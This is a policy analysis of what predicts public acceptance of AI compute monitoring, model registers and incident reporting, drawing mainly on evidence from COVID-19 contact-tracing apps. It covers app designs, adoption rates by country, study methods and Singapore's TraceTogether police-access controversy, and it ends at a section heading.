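# What predicts public acceptance of AI monitoring and compute oversight

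## Tracing apps, AI oversight schemes and the meaning of acceptance

Public acceptance of AI oversight is people's willingness to approve of, take part in, or at least not obstruct the schemes an authority uses to monitor how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Some proposed schemes would track the chips and data centres that train AI models. Others would keep an official list of the models, or collect reports when an AI system causes harm. Few studies have asked what makes the public accept such schemes. Far more research covers the contact-tracing apps of the COVID-19 pandemic, an earlier monitoring system that governments built in a hurry and then had to persuade people to use.

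### How a tracing app works

Contact tracing means finding people who may have caught a disease from an infected person, so that they can isolate before passing it on. Health workers traditionally do this by interviewing patients. That was often too slow for COVID-19, since early estimates put about half of transmission before the first symptoms. Patients also couldn't name strangers they had been near. A contact-tracing app records which other phones were nearby and warns the user if the owner of one of them tests positive. Most of these apps used Bluetooth, the short-range radio in every smartphone.

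Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, set out the method in full. They were a group of mostly European academics promoting their own protocol, DP-3T. In its simplest version each phone holds a secret random number, the seed. Every day the phone replaces the seed by running it through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do forwards and practically impossible to reverse:

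SK<sub>t</sub> = H(SK<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here SK<sub>t</sub> is the seed for day t and H is the hash function. The phone computes a batch of random-looking identifiers from the day's seed and broadcasts each one for L minutes. It needs (24 × 60)/L identifiers a day, or 96 if L is 15. Nobody without the seed can link one identifier to another, so a shop with a Bluetooth receiver cannot use them to follow a customer for long.

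Other phones nearby pick up the identifier and log it, along with the day and the signal strength, a rough guide to distance. The log stays on the phone for 14 days. If a user tests positive, the health authority authorises an upload, and the user can then have the phone send a server the seed from their first contagious day. Other phones regularly download these seeds, regenerate the identifiers the infected users' phones sent out from that day on, and check their own logs for them. A phone warns its user if a match was close enough for long enough. The hash cannot be reversed, so the seed reveals nothing from earlier days. After the upload, the infected user's phone picks a new seed.

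Adoption mattered so much because both people in an encounter need the app. If a share *a* of the population uses it and people mix at random, it covers *a*² of encounters, which is 36 per cent at 60 per cent adoption but only 4 per cent at 20 per cent. Masel, Petrie and colleagues (2023), several of whom had worked on such apps, note in *Combatting SARS-CoV-2 With Digital Contact Tracing and Notification* that real coverage is probably a little better, because users tend to know other users. Besides the two installations, they list four other conditions: the app must judge the encounter risky, the infected person must get a timely diagnosis, the warning must go out quickly, and its recipient must change their behaviour. If each of the six conditions were met 80 per cent of the time, transmission would fall by 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent.

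### Centralised and decentralised designs

DP-3T is a decentralised design, in which each user's phone does the matching. In a centralised design, such as Singapore's TraceTogether, an authority's server does it. TraceTogether's server held a permanent pseudonym for every user and issued temporary identifiers derived from it. An infected user uploaded the identifiers their phone had received, the server turned each one back into a permanent pseudonym, and the authority could contact the people at risk.

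Britain's National Health Service (NHS) also planned a centralised app but abandoned it in June 2020. Levy (2020) described the design on behalf of the National Cyber Security Centre in *High level privacy and security design for NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*. Users could report symptoms without waiting for a test and donate a log of up to 28 days of contacts. The server could use these logs to build a graph linking phones that had been near each other, with the time and signal strength of each contact and a pseudonym and postal district for each phone.

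| | Centralised design | Decentralised design |
|---|---|---|
| What an infected user's phone uploads | Identifiers it received from other phones | Keys to the identifiers it sent |
| Can the authority see who was exposed? | Yes, at least by pseudonym; in TraceTogether, by phone number | No, unless the person gets in touch |
| Can it map who meets whom? | Yes, more fully with each upload | No |
| Can it link a phone's broadcasts over time? | Yes, for any user whose broadcasts it collects | Only for users who have uploaded, and only for their contagious period |

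Levy held that the graph contained too little to re-identify anyone, and that the risk would come if someone added data to it or joined it to other records. Troncoso and colleagues thought it was easy to re-identify people in such graphs, for instance by matching them against another network whose members are named. Both saw the danger in combining the graph with other data, so their positions are closer than they look. But Levy's assurance depended on the NHS behaving well, while the DP-3T group wanted a system that would stay private even if someone seized the server.

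Decentralisation had drawbacks for health authorities. Levy expected that Britain would have to wait for test results instead of acting on symptoms, because without central checks a malicious user could set off false alarms. Officials would also be unable to see the risk that an infected person posed to others. The DP-3T group noted that most centralised designs were open to false alarms too, because an infected user could add a target's identifiers to the list before uploading it. The group conceded that centralised designs had one advantage, which was that they hid when and how often a user met an infected person. In a decentralised app, those details could help a technically skilled user work out who that person was.

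Apple and Google strongly influenced the choice between centralised and decentralised tracing apps. In April 2020 they announced exposure notification, a decentralised system inside the iPhone and Android operating systems on which public health authorities could build their apps. Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification* (2020) describes a system that generates a new key every 24 hours, changes its identifier about every 15 minutes, does not use location, and uploads nothing without the user's consent. Apps outside the system ran poorly in the background, especially on iPhones, so governments that dropped a centralised design may have done so for engineering as well as political reasons.

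### What AI oversight would record

In this field, "compute" means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for overseeing compute rather than data or software: large training runs need buildings and electricity that are hard to hide, governments can restrict who gets the chips, and the calculations can be counted. The unit of counting is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. European Union law, for example, places extra duties on models whose training took more than 10²⁵ of them.

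Compute monitoring is any scheme that lets an overseer learn where AI chips are, who uses them or how large the training runs on them are. It covers cloud companies, other chip owners, and the AI developers who rent from them. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, network traffic and power draw for billing. Identity checks would add who is behind an account and what they want the chips for. Meters on the chips could one day count operations directly, though Ansari judges that these still need years of research and development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report, says that locating chips is often a necessary first step towards checking their use. In domestic schemes, a regulator would see the cloud company's reports, and under a treaty foreign inspectors might see some of them too. In one proposal Ansari describes, cloud companies would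 add up each customer's chip-hours and flag any customer nearing a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

A model register is an official list of AI models or systems with required facts about each. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that national governments keep one for frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time. Governments would monitor developers, who would have to file standard commercial facts and specific safety information before releasing a qualifying model. The government would hold this information, and how much of it the public could read would depend on the register's design.

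Incident reporting is a duty or channel for telling an authority about harm or near-harm involving an AI system. It is used to monitor systems already in use and the companies behind them. Under a template described in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a report might give the type of incident, the severity of the harm, who suffered it, technical data and the context. Who receives the reports varies widely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to American aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries' arrangements, looks for sharing between institutions or notices to the public, and for published records of particular incidents.

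### Support, adoption and resistance

"Acceptance" covers several things that need to be measured separately. One is support, which means approving of a policy when asked. In *Americans' perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic*, Zhang, Kreps and colleagues (2020) surveyed about 2,000 American adults in June 2020 and found that 42 per cent supported the government encouraging everyone to use a tracing app.

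Adoption means installing or using a tool oneself. Zhang and colleagues separately asked smartphone owners how likely they were to download an app, but their answers are only forecasts. Researchers use the term "intention-behaviour gap" for the difference between the share of people who say they would use a tool and the share who actually use it. Even installation can overstate use. Masel and colleagues report that in 2020 and 2021, 17 to 25 per cent of people in England and Wales had switched on Bluetooth exchanges in the app that the NHS eventually launched.

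Acceptance can also mean no more than the absence of active resistance. Germany's first plan for a contact tracing app failed by this standard, because it met resistance before there was anything to install. *Adoption of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (Seto, Challa and Ware, 2021) reports that the government had intended a centralised app but moved to a decentralised one after much criticism.

A scheme can have adoption, support or resistance without the others. When India required smartphone owners to have its tracing app to move freely in public, adoption rose sharply, but those installations are weak evidence of support. The public mostly has nothing to install for AI oversight, so support and resistance are the main things to measure. The nearest equivalent to adoption is a member of the public filing an incident report.

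### What might explain acceptance

Institutional trust is the belief that a particular body will act competently and keep its word. Masel and colleagues conclude from the research that trust in government predicts adoption more strongly and consistently than privacy does.

Privacy design covers the technical limits on what a system collects and who can see it. The DP-3T group predicted in 2020 that only apps with privacy built in were likely to win wide acceptance, partly because such protection would give people confidence. If that reason is right, good design increases acceptance by increasing trust, and a study that treats design and trust as competing predictors will understate the effect of design. Masel and colleagues suspect that a clever decentralised scheme may instead leave people less trusting than a plain sign-in sheet would, because the scheme is hard to understand.

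Legal safeguards are rules on what an authority may do with a system it already has. Purpose limitation forbids the authority from using data for anything but the purpose it was gathered for. A sunset clause ends a measure, or requires the deletion of its data, at a set date or event. Both guard against function creep, the later use of a monitoring system for purposes beyond the one announced. Privacy designs try to make misuse impossible, but legal safeguards only forbid it, so a citizen who distrusts the government may well distrust these safeguards too.

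Framing is how someone describes a scheme, as distinct from the scheme's substance. Apple and Google renamed their system from "contact tracing" to "exposure notification" within weeks of announcing it.

Any apparent effect of these four should be checked against more ordinary explanations. People may install an app because they find it useful; the NHS app also let them order tests and get the results. They may have no real choice, as in India. Installing the app may be easy, as in Ontario, where the government sent an alert to people's phones with download instructions. Or people may install it because others do, a pattern that Zhang and colleagues call conditional cooperation. Singapore's high adoption fits several explanations at once, because its government enjoyed high trust, promised to relax some restrictions as adoption rose, and eventually required the app or a substitute token for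 entry to public places.

### Why the app record is useful, and what each kind of evidence can show

By November 2020, 47 countries had introduced a tracing app or planned to, and 36 of the apps used Bluetooth. Researchers who study public attitudes rarely see so many governments try roughly the same thing within months, with different designs and rules. The apps also produced data on what people did, which opinion polls on AI cannot provide.

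Comparisons between countries draw on that record directly. But countries differ in trust, law, app design and the course of the epidemic all at once, and a few dozen cases are too few to separate the effects of so many causes. Before-and-after studies compare a single population before and after a government changed a design or a rule. Both approaches rely on natural experiments, meaning they estimate the effect of a cause from a difference or change that researchers did not control. A before-and-after study can do this only if nothing else that matters changed at the same time, but in a pandemic other things usually change too.

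Surveys link people's beliefs to their choices, but people don't always act on the reasons they give. Masel and colleagues report that in one-time surveys, 20 to 25 per cent of respondents cited privacy as a reason for not installing an app, yet a study that followed people over time found no causal effect of privacy concerns. Someone who never got round to installing the app might still give privacy as the reason.

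Randomised experiments deal with that problem by letting chance decide what each person sees. In a conjoint experiment, researchers vary several features of a proposal at once and estimate the effect of each. Zhang and colleagues had every respondent read one short news article about an imaginary app, varying its developer, name, data storage, expiry date, technology and the share of smartphone owners who would need to use it. Differences in the answers show which features changed people's stated willingness to download the app. But respondents were reacting to a description, and its wording can influence their answers. For example, the article stated that decentralised storage protected users' data better, which someone browsing an app store might never have learned.

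## App adoption compared across countries

By late 2020, about 2 per cent of Croatians, about half of Finns and more than 90 per cent of people in Qatar had downloaded their country's contact-tracing app. It is hard to tell from these differences what makes people adopt a monitoring system, because the figures are not fully comparable and the countries also differ in other ways.

The table covers eleven countries. Most of its figures come from the supplement to *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies* (Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2021), which gives download counts collected from app websites and press reports. Iceland's figure comes from *Quality and Adoption of COVID-19 Tracing Apps and Recommendations for Development* (Kahnbach, Lehr and colleagues, 2021), a review of European apps, and Japan's from *Systematic scoping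 review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness* (Bannister-Tyrrell, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which covers the Western Pacific. Qatar's is an estimate by the app-analytics firm Sensor Tower, published by the news site Quartz. The supplement dates the Australian and Indian counts to 7 April 2020, but the year must be a mistake for 2021, since India's app was only five days old on that date and Australia's did not come out until 26 April 2020.

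| Country | Share of population | Date of count | Design | Voluntary or compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 92% (of people aged 14 and over) | Mid-2020 | Centralised, with location | Compulsory |
| Singapore | 82% | April 2021 | Centralised | Voluntary at first, later compulsory in many settings |
| Finland | 45% | November 2020 | Decentralised | Voluntary |
| Iceland | 40% | Late 2020 | Location log kept on the phone | Voluntary |
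| Switzerland | 35% | April 2021 | Decentralised | Voluntary |
| Germany | 32% | April 2021 | Decentralised | Voluntary |
| United Kingdom | 31% | December 2020 | Decentralised | Voluntary |
| Australia | 28% | April 2021 | Centralised | Voluntary |
| Japan | 21% | March 2021 | Decentralised | Voluntary |
| France | 19% | March 2021 | Centralised | Voluntary |
| India | 13% | April 2021 | Centralised, with location | Compulsory for many workers and some districts in 2020 |

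### Downloads, registrations and active users

Every percentage in the table is the number of downloads or registrations divided by the population, so it includes people who deleted the app or never switched it on. In Switzerland, downloads reached 35 per cent of the population, but Masel and colleagues put adoption at 19 per cent. They put Dutch adoption at 10 to 16 per cent, while Kahnbach and colleagues counted downloads equal to 25 per cent of the population.

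Deletion probably explains little of the gap. Kahnbach and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which only 5 per cent of users had uninstalled the app. In the German surveys by Kozyreva and colleagues, more than 90 per cent of those who had downloaded the app still had it. About three-quarters of them generally kept Bluetooth on, and another 18 per cent switched it on when they left the house. If those answers are accurate, downloads indicate use fairly well in Germany but poorly in Switzerland, and a ranking by active use could differ quite a bit from the table.

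About 7 million people in Australia, or 28 per cent of the population, registered with the country's app, COVIDSafe. (One study summarised by Bannister-Tyrrell and colleagues gives the same 7 million as "approximately 20%", apparently because of an arithmetical error.) In three surveys of adults, between 37 and 44 per cent said they had downloaded it. Researchers in New South Wales checked 619 people with confirmed infections between May and November 2020 and found that 137 (22 per cent) had used the app while infectious. This last figure is the most informative because it covers the people whose contacts needed a warning.

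Adoption rates also differ because sources divide by different populations. Sensor Tower estimated that 127.6 million people in India had installed the national app by mid-2020, which it reported as 12.5 per cent of the population. Kozyreva and colleagues reported over a third more downloads by April 2021, 173.7 million, but a share of only 13 per cent, because they divided by the whole population and Sensor Tower divided by the number of people aged 14 or over. Figures for the NHS app, which served only England and Wales, differ for a similar reason. Kozyreva and colleagues divided 20.9 million downloads by the population of the whole United Kingdom and got 31 per cent. Kahnbach and colleagues counted slightly fewer downloads, 20.4 million, but got 36 per cent because they treated Scotland separately.

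The date of a count matters even more. Singapore's app had 860,000 users two weeks after its launch. *The Fallibility of Contact-Tracing Apps* (2020) gives this as 16 per cent of the population and treats it as disappointing for a country with high trust in government. A year later the figure was 82 per cent. Some published lists mix old and new counts without warning. *Considerations for the Design and Implementation of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (Osmanlliu, Rafie and colleagues, 2021) gives adoption "as of March 2021" as 3.6 per cent in France and 6.1 per cent in Japan, but other sources give 19 and 21 per cent for the same month. The French figure probably predates the relaunch of France's app in October 2020, and the Japanese one also looks several months old.

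Estimates differ most for New Zealand. Bannister-Tyrrell and colleagues report that adoption in the Western Pacific ranged from 14.6 to 92.7 per cent. The highest figure comes from an online survey that asked 261 self-selected New Zealanders whether they had ever downloaded the app. Masel and colleagues put New Zealand at 13 per cent because they looked at the Bluetooth function, which the government later added to an app for scanning codes at the doors of shops and offices. Both figures may be right, but a researcher comparing countries could reach opposite conclusions about New Zealanders depending on which one they used.

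### Compulsion in Qatar, India and China

Qatar's app reached 92 per cent adoption, but anyone who refused it risked up to three years in prison and a fine of $55,000. Quartz also reported that a flaw in the app had left the national ID numbers, health status and location data of more than a million users open to hackers. Adoption in those circumstances is not evidence that people trusted the government or liked how the app handled their data. Among the 22 countries in Sensor Tower's data, Israel was second at 22 per cent, and only five countries had reached 15 per cent.

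China has no comparable adoption rate because Alipay and WeChat, which hundreds of millions of people already had on their phones, gained the tracing feature automatically. Use was compulsory from the start. Bannister-Tyrrell and colleagues describe a system that tracked users by satellite positioning, pooled the data centrally and assigned each person a risk category. This "health code" determined whether someone could enter public spaces and whether they had to isolate or take a test.

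India's government required public and private sector workers, and everyone living in badly affected "containment zones", to install its app, Aarogya Setu. Adoption as a share of the population still looks low, partly because many Indians had no smartphone. The share of smartphone owners who installed the app would be much higher, and would be a fairer measure of the mandate's effect.

Compulsion surely added users in India, but the timing of the app's growth also suggests that it was not the only cause of the sharp rise in adoption. Sensor Tower estimates that 80.8 million of the first 127.6 million downloads came in April 2020, before the national order of 1 May covering all workplaces. Officials promoted the app hard that month, and some employers may have required it before the order.

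By March 2022, 17 of the 37 countries and areas in the Western Pacific had introduced some form of digital contact tracing, according to Bannister-Tyrrell and colleagues. Ten kept it voluntary, China made it compulsory from the start, and six, including Singapore, Vietnam and Brunei, later made it compulsory in some or most public settings. A high adoption figure from any of those six could reflect willingness, the later requirement, or both, depending on when adoption was measured.

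Finland, Ireland and Iceland all reached 40 per cent adoption or more with voluntary apps. None of them came near Qatar's figure, so in any comparison that pools voluntary and compulsory apps, differences at the top of the range will mostly reflect whether the app was compulsory.

### European apps under similar law

Kahnbach and colleagues compared 21 apps from the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. They included only voluntary apps, so that compulsion would not affect the comparison. Each app also had to have been launched by a national health authority at least four weeks earlier, be available for anyone to download and have an English version. All the countries applied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or equivalent rules. The team asked each developer for the app's number of downloads, used published statistics when it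 got no answer, and divided the downloads by the country's population.

Average adoption was 22.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. Finland was highest at 51 per cent, followed by Ireland at 45 and Iceland at 40. Italy, France and Estonia each had about 17 per cent. Poland had 4 per cent and Croatia 2.

General data-protection law and the voluntary status of the apps were much the same in all these countries, so they cannot by themselves explain why adoption in Finland was 25 times that in Croatia. The GDPR may still have raised adoption everywhere by the same amount, which a comparison among countries that all had it could not detect. Law could also have contributed to the difference, because governments could add their own rules for a particular app, and identical rules may reassure people more in a country where they expect officials to obey them.

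Design does not explain the spread either. Six of the ten apps that Kozyreva and colleagues list used the decentralised system from Apple and Google, and their download shares ranged from 15 per cent in Spain to 45 per cent in Finland. The other four ranged from 13 per cent in India to 82 per cent in Singapore. Australia's centralised app had a higher download share than the decentralised apps in Italy and Spain. A decentralised design did not guarantee high adoption, though it may have helped in every country that chose one.

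What Kahnbach and colleagues mainly wanted to test was the quality of the apps. Four raters, two from digital health research and two from the study of how people use computers, scored each app independently on 18 items, using a standard scale from 1 (inadequate) to 5 (excellent). The items covered how engaging the app was, how well it functioned, how it looked and how good its information was. Overall scores fell in a narrow band, from 3.53 for Iceland's app to 4.42 for Ireland's. The researchers then fitted a line relating adoption to the score:

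adoption (%) = −55.7 + 19.8 × quality score

On this line, an app with a perfect score of 5 would reach about 44 per cent adoption. The researchers concluded that better design, especially more engaging design, could raise adoption considerably.

The evidence that an app's quality affected its adoption is weak. The correlation between overall quality and adoption was 0.35, so quality accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in adoption. With 21 apps, a correlation at least that large would turn up by chance roughly one time in eight even if quality had no effect. Kahnbach and colleagues acknowledged this, and reported any correlation of at least medium size because a significance test on so small a sample was likely to miss real effects. Of the 18 individual items, only how well the app suited its target group gave a significant result. If none of the items had a real effect and they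 were independent, 18 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would still produce at least one significant result about 60 per cent of the time.

Individual countries also fit the line badly. Iceland's app had the lowest quality score but the third-highest adoption. Poland's was the second most engaging, with a symptom diary, a contact diary and a personal greeting, but hardly anyone downloaded it. No app scored above 4.42, so the prediction for a perfect app lies outside the observed range. The study's 80 per cent range for that prediction was 25 to 61 per cent.

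### Government developers and privacy scores

Counting apps instead of countries gives a larger sample. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Country- and app-level factors affecting the adoption and evaluation*, gathered 267 COVID-19 apps from 68 countries and global organisations in early 2021. Governments developed 135 of them, and 114 offered contact tracing. The rest provided health information, connected users with doctors or checked that people were staying in quarantine. Only Google's app store publishes install numbers, so the adoption analysis covered 169 apps and left out iPhones.

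The researchers used a count regression to estimate how many times as many installs one kind of app had as another, with other recorded features held equal. Government apps had about 8.2 times as many installs as apps from companies, universities and other developers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.4 to 19.6. Apps with contact tracing had about 4.5 times as many as apps without it. Neither democracy nor the number of infections at launch had a statistically significant effect. But the interval for democracy ran from about a quarter as many installs to more than twice as many, so democracy could have a large effect in either direction.

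Wu and colleagues suggest that the popularity of government apps is indirect evidence of rising trust in governments during the pandemic. They did not measure trust, and they acknowledge that they could not tell voluntary from compulsory use. A government's app could also be more popular because a health ministry can advertise it on national television, connect it to the testing system, and require it at the door of a restaurant, none of which a university can do. Users rated government apps lower, by 0.37 points on a scale of 1 to 5, so they may have installed them more often simply because they needed them.

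The largest install count in the analysis is 10 million, so it must have either omitted or undercounted India's app, which has well over 100 million downloads. The study is better evidence about which apps succeed in a crowded app store than about why some countries adopt their official app and others do not.

Privacy might still separate the successful apps from the failures. *State of the Art in Adoption of Contact Tracing Apps* (Kolasa, Mazzi and colleagues, 2021) compared 21 apps from around the world against 16 minimum requirements. Ten concerned privacy, such as consent, encryption and voluntary use, and six concerned usefulness to public health. An app gained a point for each requirement it met, lost one for each it failed, and scored zero where the researchers found no information. Australia's COVIDSafe and Switzerland's SwissCovid met all ten privacy requirements and scored highest,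 with 15 points each. China's Alipay Health Code scored lowest, with −3. All the apps were voluntary except Alipay Health Code, Aarogya Setu and Bahrain's BeAware.

Despite the word "adoption" in their title, Kolasa and colleagues did not measure how many people used any of these apps. Comparing their scores with the download figures does not support the idea that privacy compliance attracts users. The two top-scoring apps reached 28 and 35 per cent, which is ordinary for a rich country, while the lowest-scoring app belonged to a system that people in China could not avoid. Compulsion distorts this comparison too, because making an app compulsory lowers its score by a point but increases its use.

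### The limits of a natural experiment

Europe is a less reliable place to study these apps than Kahnbach and colleagues suggest in calling it an "excellent real-life laboratory", because governments chose their apps themselves, often with the expected public reaction in mind. Germany, for example, gave up its centralised plan after criticism. In a laboratory the researcher decides who gets which treatment, and in a good natural experiment something unrelated to the outcome decides it, such as a lottery or an arbitrary border. If a government picks a more private design because its citizens are unusually suspicious, adoption may stay low and the design will look useless even if it helped.

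The choices were also not independent of one another. The civil-liberties network Liberties reports in *Worst Privacy Fears Around Contact-tracing Apps Didn’t Materialise* that many EU governments favoured sending contact data to a central server at the start of the pandemic, and it gives the technology companies part of the credit for preventing this. When fifteen countries adopt the system Apple and Google offer, their choices are closer to one decision than to fifteen.

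With 21 countries, a correlation must exceed about 0.43 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so a study this size will often miss a moderate effect even when it tests only one explanation. Distinguishing the effects of several explanations would take many more countries.

The epidemics differed enormously between countries. Bannister-Tyrrell and colleagues note that the Cook Islands launched an app in June 2020, about twenty months before their first reported case, and that Fiji launched one just before several months without any reported cases. People there had much less reason to install an app than people in London or Milan. Infections can also fall because of adoption, or for the same reasons that adoption rises. Kahnbach and colleagues found a correlation of −0.61 between a country's adoption and its later infection rate, a much stronger relationship than the one with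 quality. Taken literally, their fitted line implies that infections would vanish once 60 per cent of people had the app. More likely, cautious populations both installed apps and kept their distance, and the researchers think that other factors played a considerable role.

*Why can governments use regulation but not technology?* (Jankovic, 2020) summarises a comparison of 24 countries in November 2020. Only three had download rates above 40 per cent, and adoption showed no relationship with how long the app had been available, so late launches do not generally explain the low figures. Singapore's rise from 16 to 82 per cent shows that time could still matter a great deal within one country, especially when the rules changed.

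Comparisons of app adoption leave out countries that never launched an app. Cullen International's *COVID 19 latest developments on contact tracing apps in Europe* (2020) covers 14 countries, two of which, Sweden and Slovakia, had launched no app by November 2020. If governments tend not to launch apps when they expect few people to sign up, studies of existing apps will miss some of the least receptive populations and make voluntary schemes look more promising than they are.

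### National adoption and trust

An obvious test of the trust explanation is whether a country's measured trust in government predicts adoption, after accounting for compulsion, smartphone ownership and the state of the epidemic. No sound study seems to have done this. Wu and colleagues had data on many countries but none on trust. A comparison of nine countries published on VoxEU, an economics site, described strikingly similar difficulties in places with little culture in common, but it was not a statistical test.

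The nearest thing to a cross-country comparison of institutional trust and app adoption is a table in *Government contact-tracing apps*, by the consultancy Chartis Research. It lists YouGov polls on how well governments were handling the pandemic beside the share of people who had downloaded an app. Approval was 79 per cent in Australia, 42 per cent in Japan and about a third in France. Downloads eventually followed the same order, at 28, 21 and 19 per cent. Britain doesn't fit the pattern, because its app overtook all three even though more people there disapproved of the government's handling than approved. Approval of a government's record in a crisis is also not quite the same as institutional trust, since people can think that ministers have blundered and still trust the health service with their data.

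Most of the evidence on trust compares individuals, not countries. *Facilitators and barriers to the adoption of mHealth apps*, a systematic review, lists 11 studies of trust and adoption, all from high-income countries, and only one found no association. But a relationship among individuals does not necessarily hold between countries. For example, Germans who are more trusting may be more likely to install an app, even if the difference in adoption between Germany and Italy depends mostly on something else.

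Public support for a contact-tracing app can be a misleading guide to how widely a country adopts it. *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19* surveyed five countries before most of the apps existed. It found high support in all of them, but relatively lower support in Germany and the United States, where people worried more about privacy and security. By late 2020, Germany's app had a download rate of 29 per cent, compared with 17 per cent in both France and Italy, although the survey answers suggested that Germany would trail those two countries.

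## Policy changes within countries as before-and-after tests

When a government changes its app partway through a pandemic, its citizens and institutions stay the same, so comparing uptake before and after the change avoids some of the problems of comparing countries such as Finland and Croatia. But governments tended to change their apps when infections were rising, and they often changed several things at once.

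### Singapore's assurance and the compulsory check-in

TraceTogether began as a voluntary app. On 5 June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of it, assured Parliament in a statement, *TraceTogether Programme* (2020), that its data was "only used for contact tracing". He explained that each phone kept its own contact records and deleted them after 25 days, and that the health ministry obtained them only if the user tested positive. By then 1.5 million people had downloaded the app. He said the government had decided not to make it compulsory "at this point in time" because it worked poorly on iPhones.

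Many Singaporeans were already wary of the app in spring 2020. In a poll reported by the South China Morning Post (2020), 45 per cent of respondents had heard of it but not downloaded it, mainly because they did not want the government tracing their movements.

The government changed course in October, when a notice from the digital ministry, MDDI's *Enable Further Safer Reopening With SafeEntry And TraceTogether Programme* (2020), announced that people would soon need either the TraceTogether app or a small Bluetooth token to check in at public places. Until then they could also scan a code with the phone's camera or show an identity card. The rule was to apply to cinemas and large religious services by mid-November, and to workplaces, schools, shopping malls and restaurants by December. The government was also handing out free tokens, and it promised to relax social restrictions further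 once 70 per cent of the population had joined TraceTogether.

Participation rose quickly. The Ministry of Health's *TraceTogether and SafeEntry* reported almost 3 million users on 29 October, roughly half the population. Participation reached 70 per cent on 21 December, according to opposition leader Pritam Singh's speech in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether* (2021), and 78 per cent by 5 January 2021. The government delayed the full check-in rule until May 2021, so most of these people joined because they expected compulsion. The tokens and the promised easing came at the same time as the announcement, so the participation figures cannot separate their effects.

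### The police disclosure and the law that followed

On 4 January 2021 Tan, a junior home affairs minister, told Parliament that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations because the Criminal Procedure Code lets them demand any data (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The next day Balakrishnan admitted that he had not thought of the code when he gave his assurance, and added that the same power covered phone and banking records (Balakrishnan, 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*).

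This was function creep on a tiny scale. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) told Parliament that the police had asked for the data only once, after a murder in May 2020, and had obtained nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app. The broken promise did more damage than the request itself. Singh reported that some people suspected the government of keeping quiet until participation passed 70 per cent, while others thought it had merely been careless. He believed the affair had eroded trust, but acknowledged that Parliament had only anecdotal evidence.

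The government apologised and took an urgent bill through Parliament in early February. The Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) let public agencies use the data only for contact tracing and for investigating and prosecuting seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, two years in prison, or both. The restriction overrode any other law, and people could refuse an order that breached it.

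The law strengthened purpose limitation compared with the previous rules, under which the police could in principle demand the data for any criminal investigation. Singh's Workers' Party supported the bill for that reason, although he would have preferred no exceptions. But the law also made permanent a use that the minister had ruled out in June, so it weakened purpose limitation relative to the government's original promise. The smaller Progress Singapore Party voted against the bill and urged the government to keep that promise (Fan, 2021, *'Trust was broken', PSP opposes TraceTogether Bill*).

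The law also contained a sunset clause without a date. The government had to stop collecting data, and then delete it, once a minister determined that the system was no longer necessary. That took almost three years. According to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), the government had deleted the data by 1 February 2024, except data connected with the 2020 murder, which the police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction.

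Hong Kong's authorities used tracing data for less serious matters. *Enforcement of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Apps* describes police checking people's records to confirm who had witnessed an assault, and a magistrate asking a defendant who had broken a bail curfew for his records. The defendant could not produce them, and the magistrate refused him bail. Singapore's list of serious offences would probably have excluded both uses.

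### What people at one hospital said

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of the acceptance and adoption of a digital contact tracing tool*, interviewed 3,943 patients and visitors at a large public hospital in Singapore between July 2020 and February 2021. They asked people whether they were willing to use TraceTogether and whether they already used it, then split the answers into three periods to match the policy changes.

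| | July–October 2020 | November–December 2020 | January–February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main events | Token distribution | Run-up to compulsory check-in | Police disclosure and new law |
| Willing to use it | 68.2% | 83.3% | 86.3% |
| Using it | 38.4% | 63.9% | 85.1% |
| Data concerns and willingness (odds ratio, 95% interval) | 0.68 (0.60 to 0.78) | 0.62 (0.52 to 0.75) | 0.53 (0.40 to 0.70) |
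| Data concerns and use (odds ratio, 95% interval) | 0.69 (0.61 to 0.77) | 0.73 (0.64 to 0.84) | 0.74 (0.59 to 0.93) |

After the disclosure, willingness rose by three percentage points and use rose by 21. The gap between them shrank from 30 points in the first period to about one in the last. The tokens probably helped, since people over 50 were no more likely than others to be using TraceTogether in the first period but had about twice the odds in the later two. However, many people had also learned that they would soon need TraceTogether to go shopping, so the smaller gap is weaker evidence that the government had removed practical obstacles than it would be in a voluntary scheme.

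The odds ratios measure how strongly worries about personal data were associated with refusal, after adjusting for the other answers the researchers included. A ratio of 1 would mean no relationship. In the last period, someone with an 86 per cent chance of being willing would have had about a 77 per cent chance if they scored one unit higher on the researchers' scale of concern. Data concerns appear to have become more strongly associated with willingness over time and slightly less with use. Compulsion could produce this pattern, because worried people would still dislike the system but use it anyway. But the intervals overlap, so both trends could be due to chance.

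Perceived usefulness was more strongly associated with willingness than data concerns were, with odds ratios between 2.0 and 2.8. People were also more likely to use TraceTogether if they thought many others did. The survey sampled different people in each period, all from one hospital, so it cannot show whether anyone changed their mind.

### Why compulsion hides a loss of trust

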